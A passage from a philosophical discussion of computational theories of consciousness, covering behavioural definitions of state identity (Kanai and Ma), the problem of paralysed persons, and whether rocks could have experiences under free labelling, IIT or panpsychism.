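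Kanai and Ma once defended a similar view. They treated two states of a system as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible series of inputs. In symbols, if *b*ₓ(*w*) is the output that a system starting in state *x* gives after the inputs *w*, then *x* and *y* are the same state when:

> *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every series of inputs *w*

They now think this misses something, because it treats a lookup table and a brain as equivalent if they behave alike. The problem is even clearer with the paralysed person. If they can produce no outputs, all their brain states count as the same state, and by this definition they are no different from a stone. Pelczar can avoid this by counting the brain's motor neurons as outputs, but only if those neurons still respond. Kanai and Ma solve it by including the effects of interfering with the system's internal parts. The matched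 rock would pass this test even if it had no way to communicate.

So connections to the world are a good guide to what a brain is doing, and they may be necessary for some of the abilities Schweizer calls mental. But experience doesn't seem to require them at every moment.

### Allowing that rocks have some experience

Some people are willing to accept that rocks have experiences, but they can mean very different things by this. Percy defines near-panpsychism as the result that wherever there is one conscious system, there are a great many others nearby. He thinks it is one of the problems that computational theories have trouble avoiding. Supporters of these theories can avoid it, but they may have to give up either the idea that it doesn't matter what a system is made of or the idea that computation explains what a mind does.

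If free labelling is enough for experience, as the original argument about rocks requires, then a rock has your present experience and that of every other person who could exist. Heating the rock or breaking it in half wouldn't change this, because new labels would fit the result equally well. Tomasik's weighting of interpretations softens this conclusion by giving the rock's human experiences almost no weight, but those experiences still come from the labels.

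A panpsychist can argue that if all matter has some kind of experience, what a piece of quartz experiences should depend on what its atoms are doing, not on anyone's brain. IIT could lead to a similar result if, by its criteria, the crystal contained small complexes. The rock as a whole might then feel nothing, just as a crowd of conscious people needn't have a mind of its own. Hitting the rock with a hammer might affect whatever its parts experience, but there would be no reason to think it caused pain.
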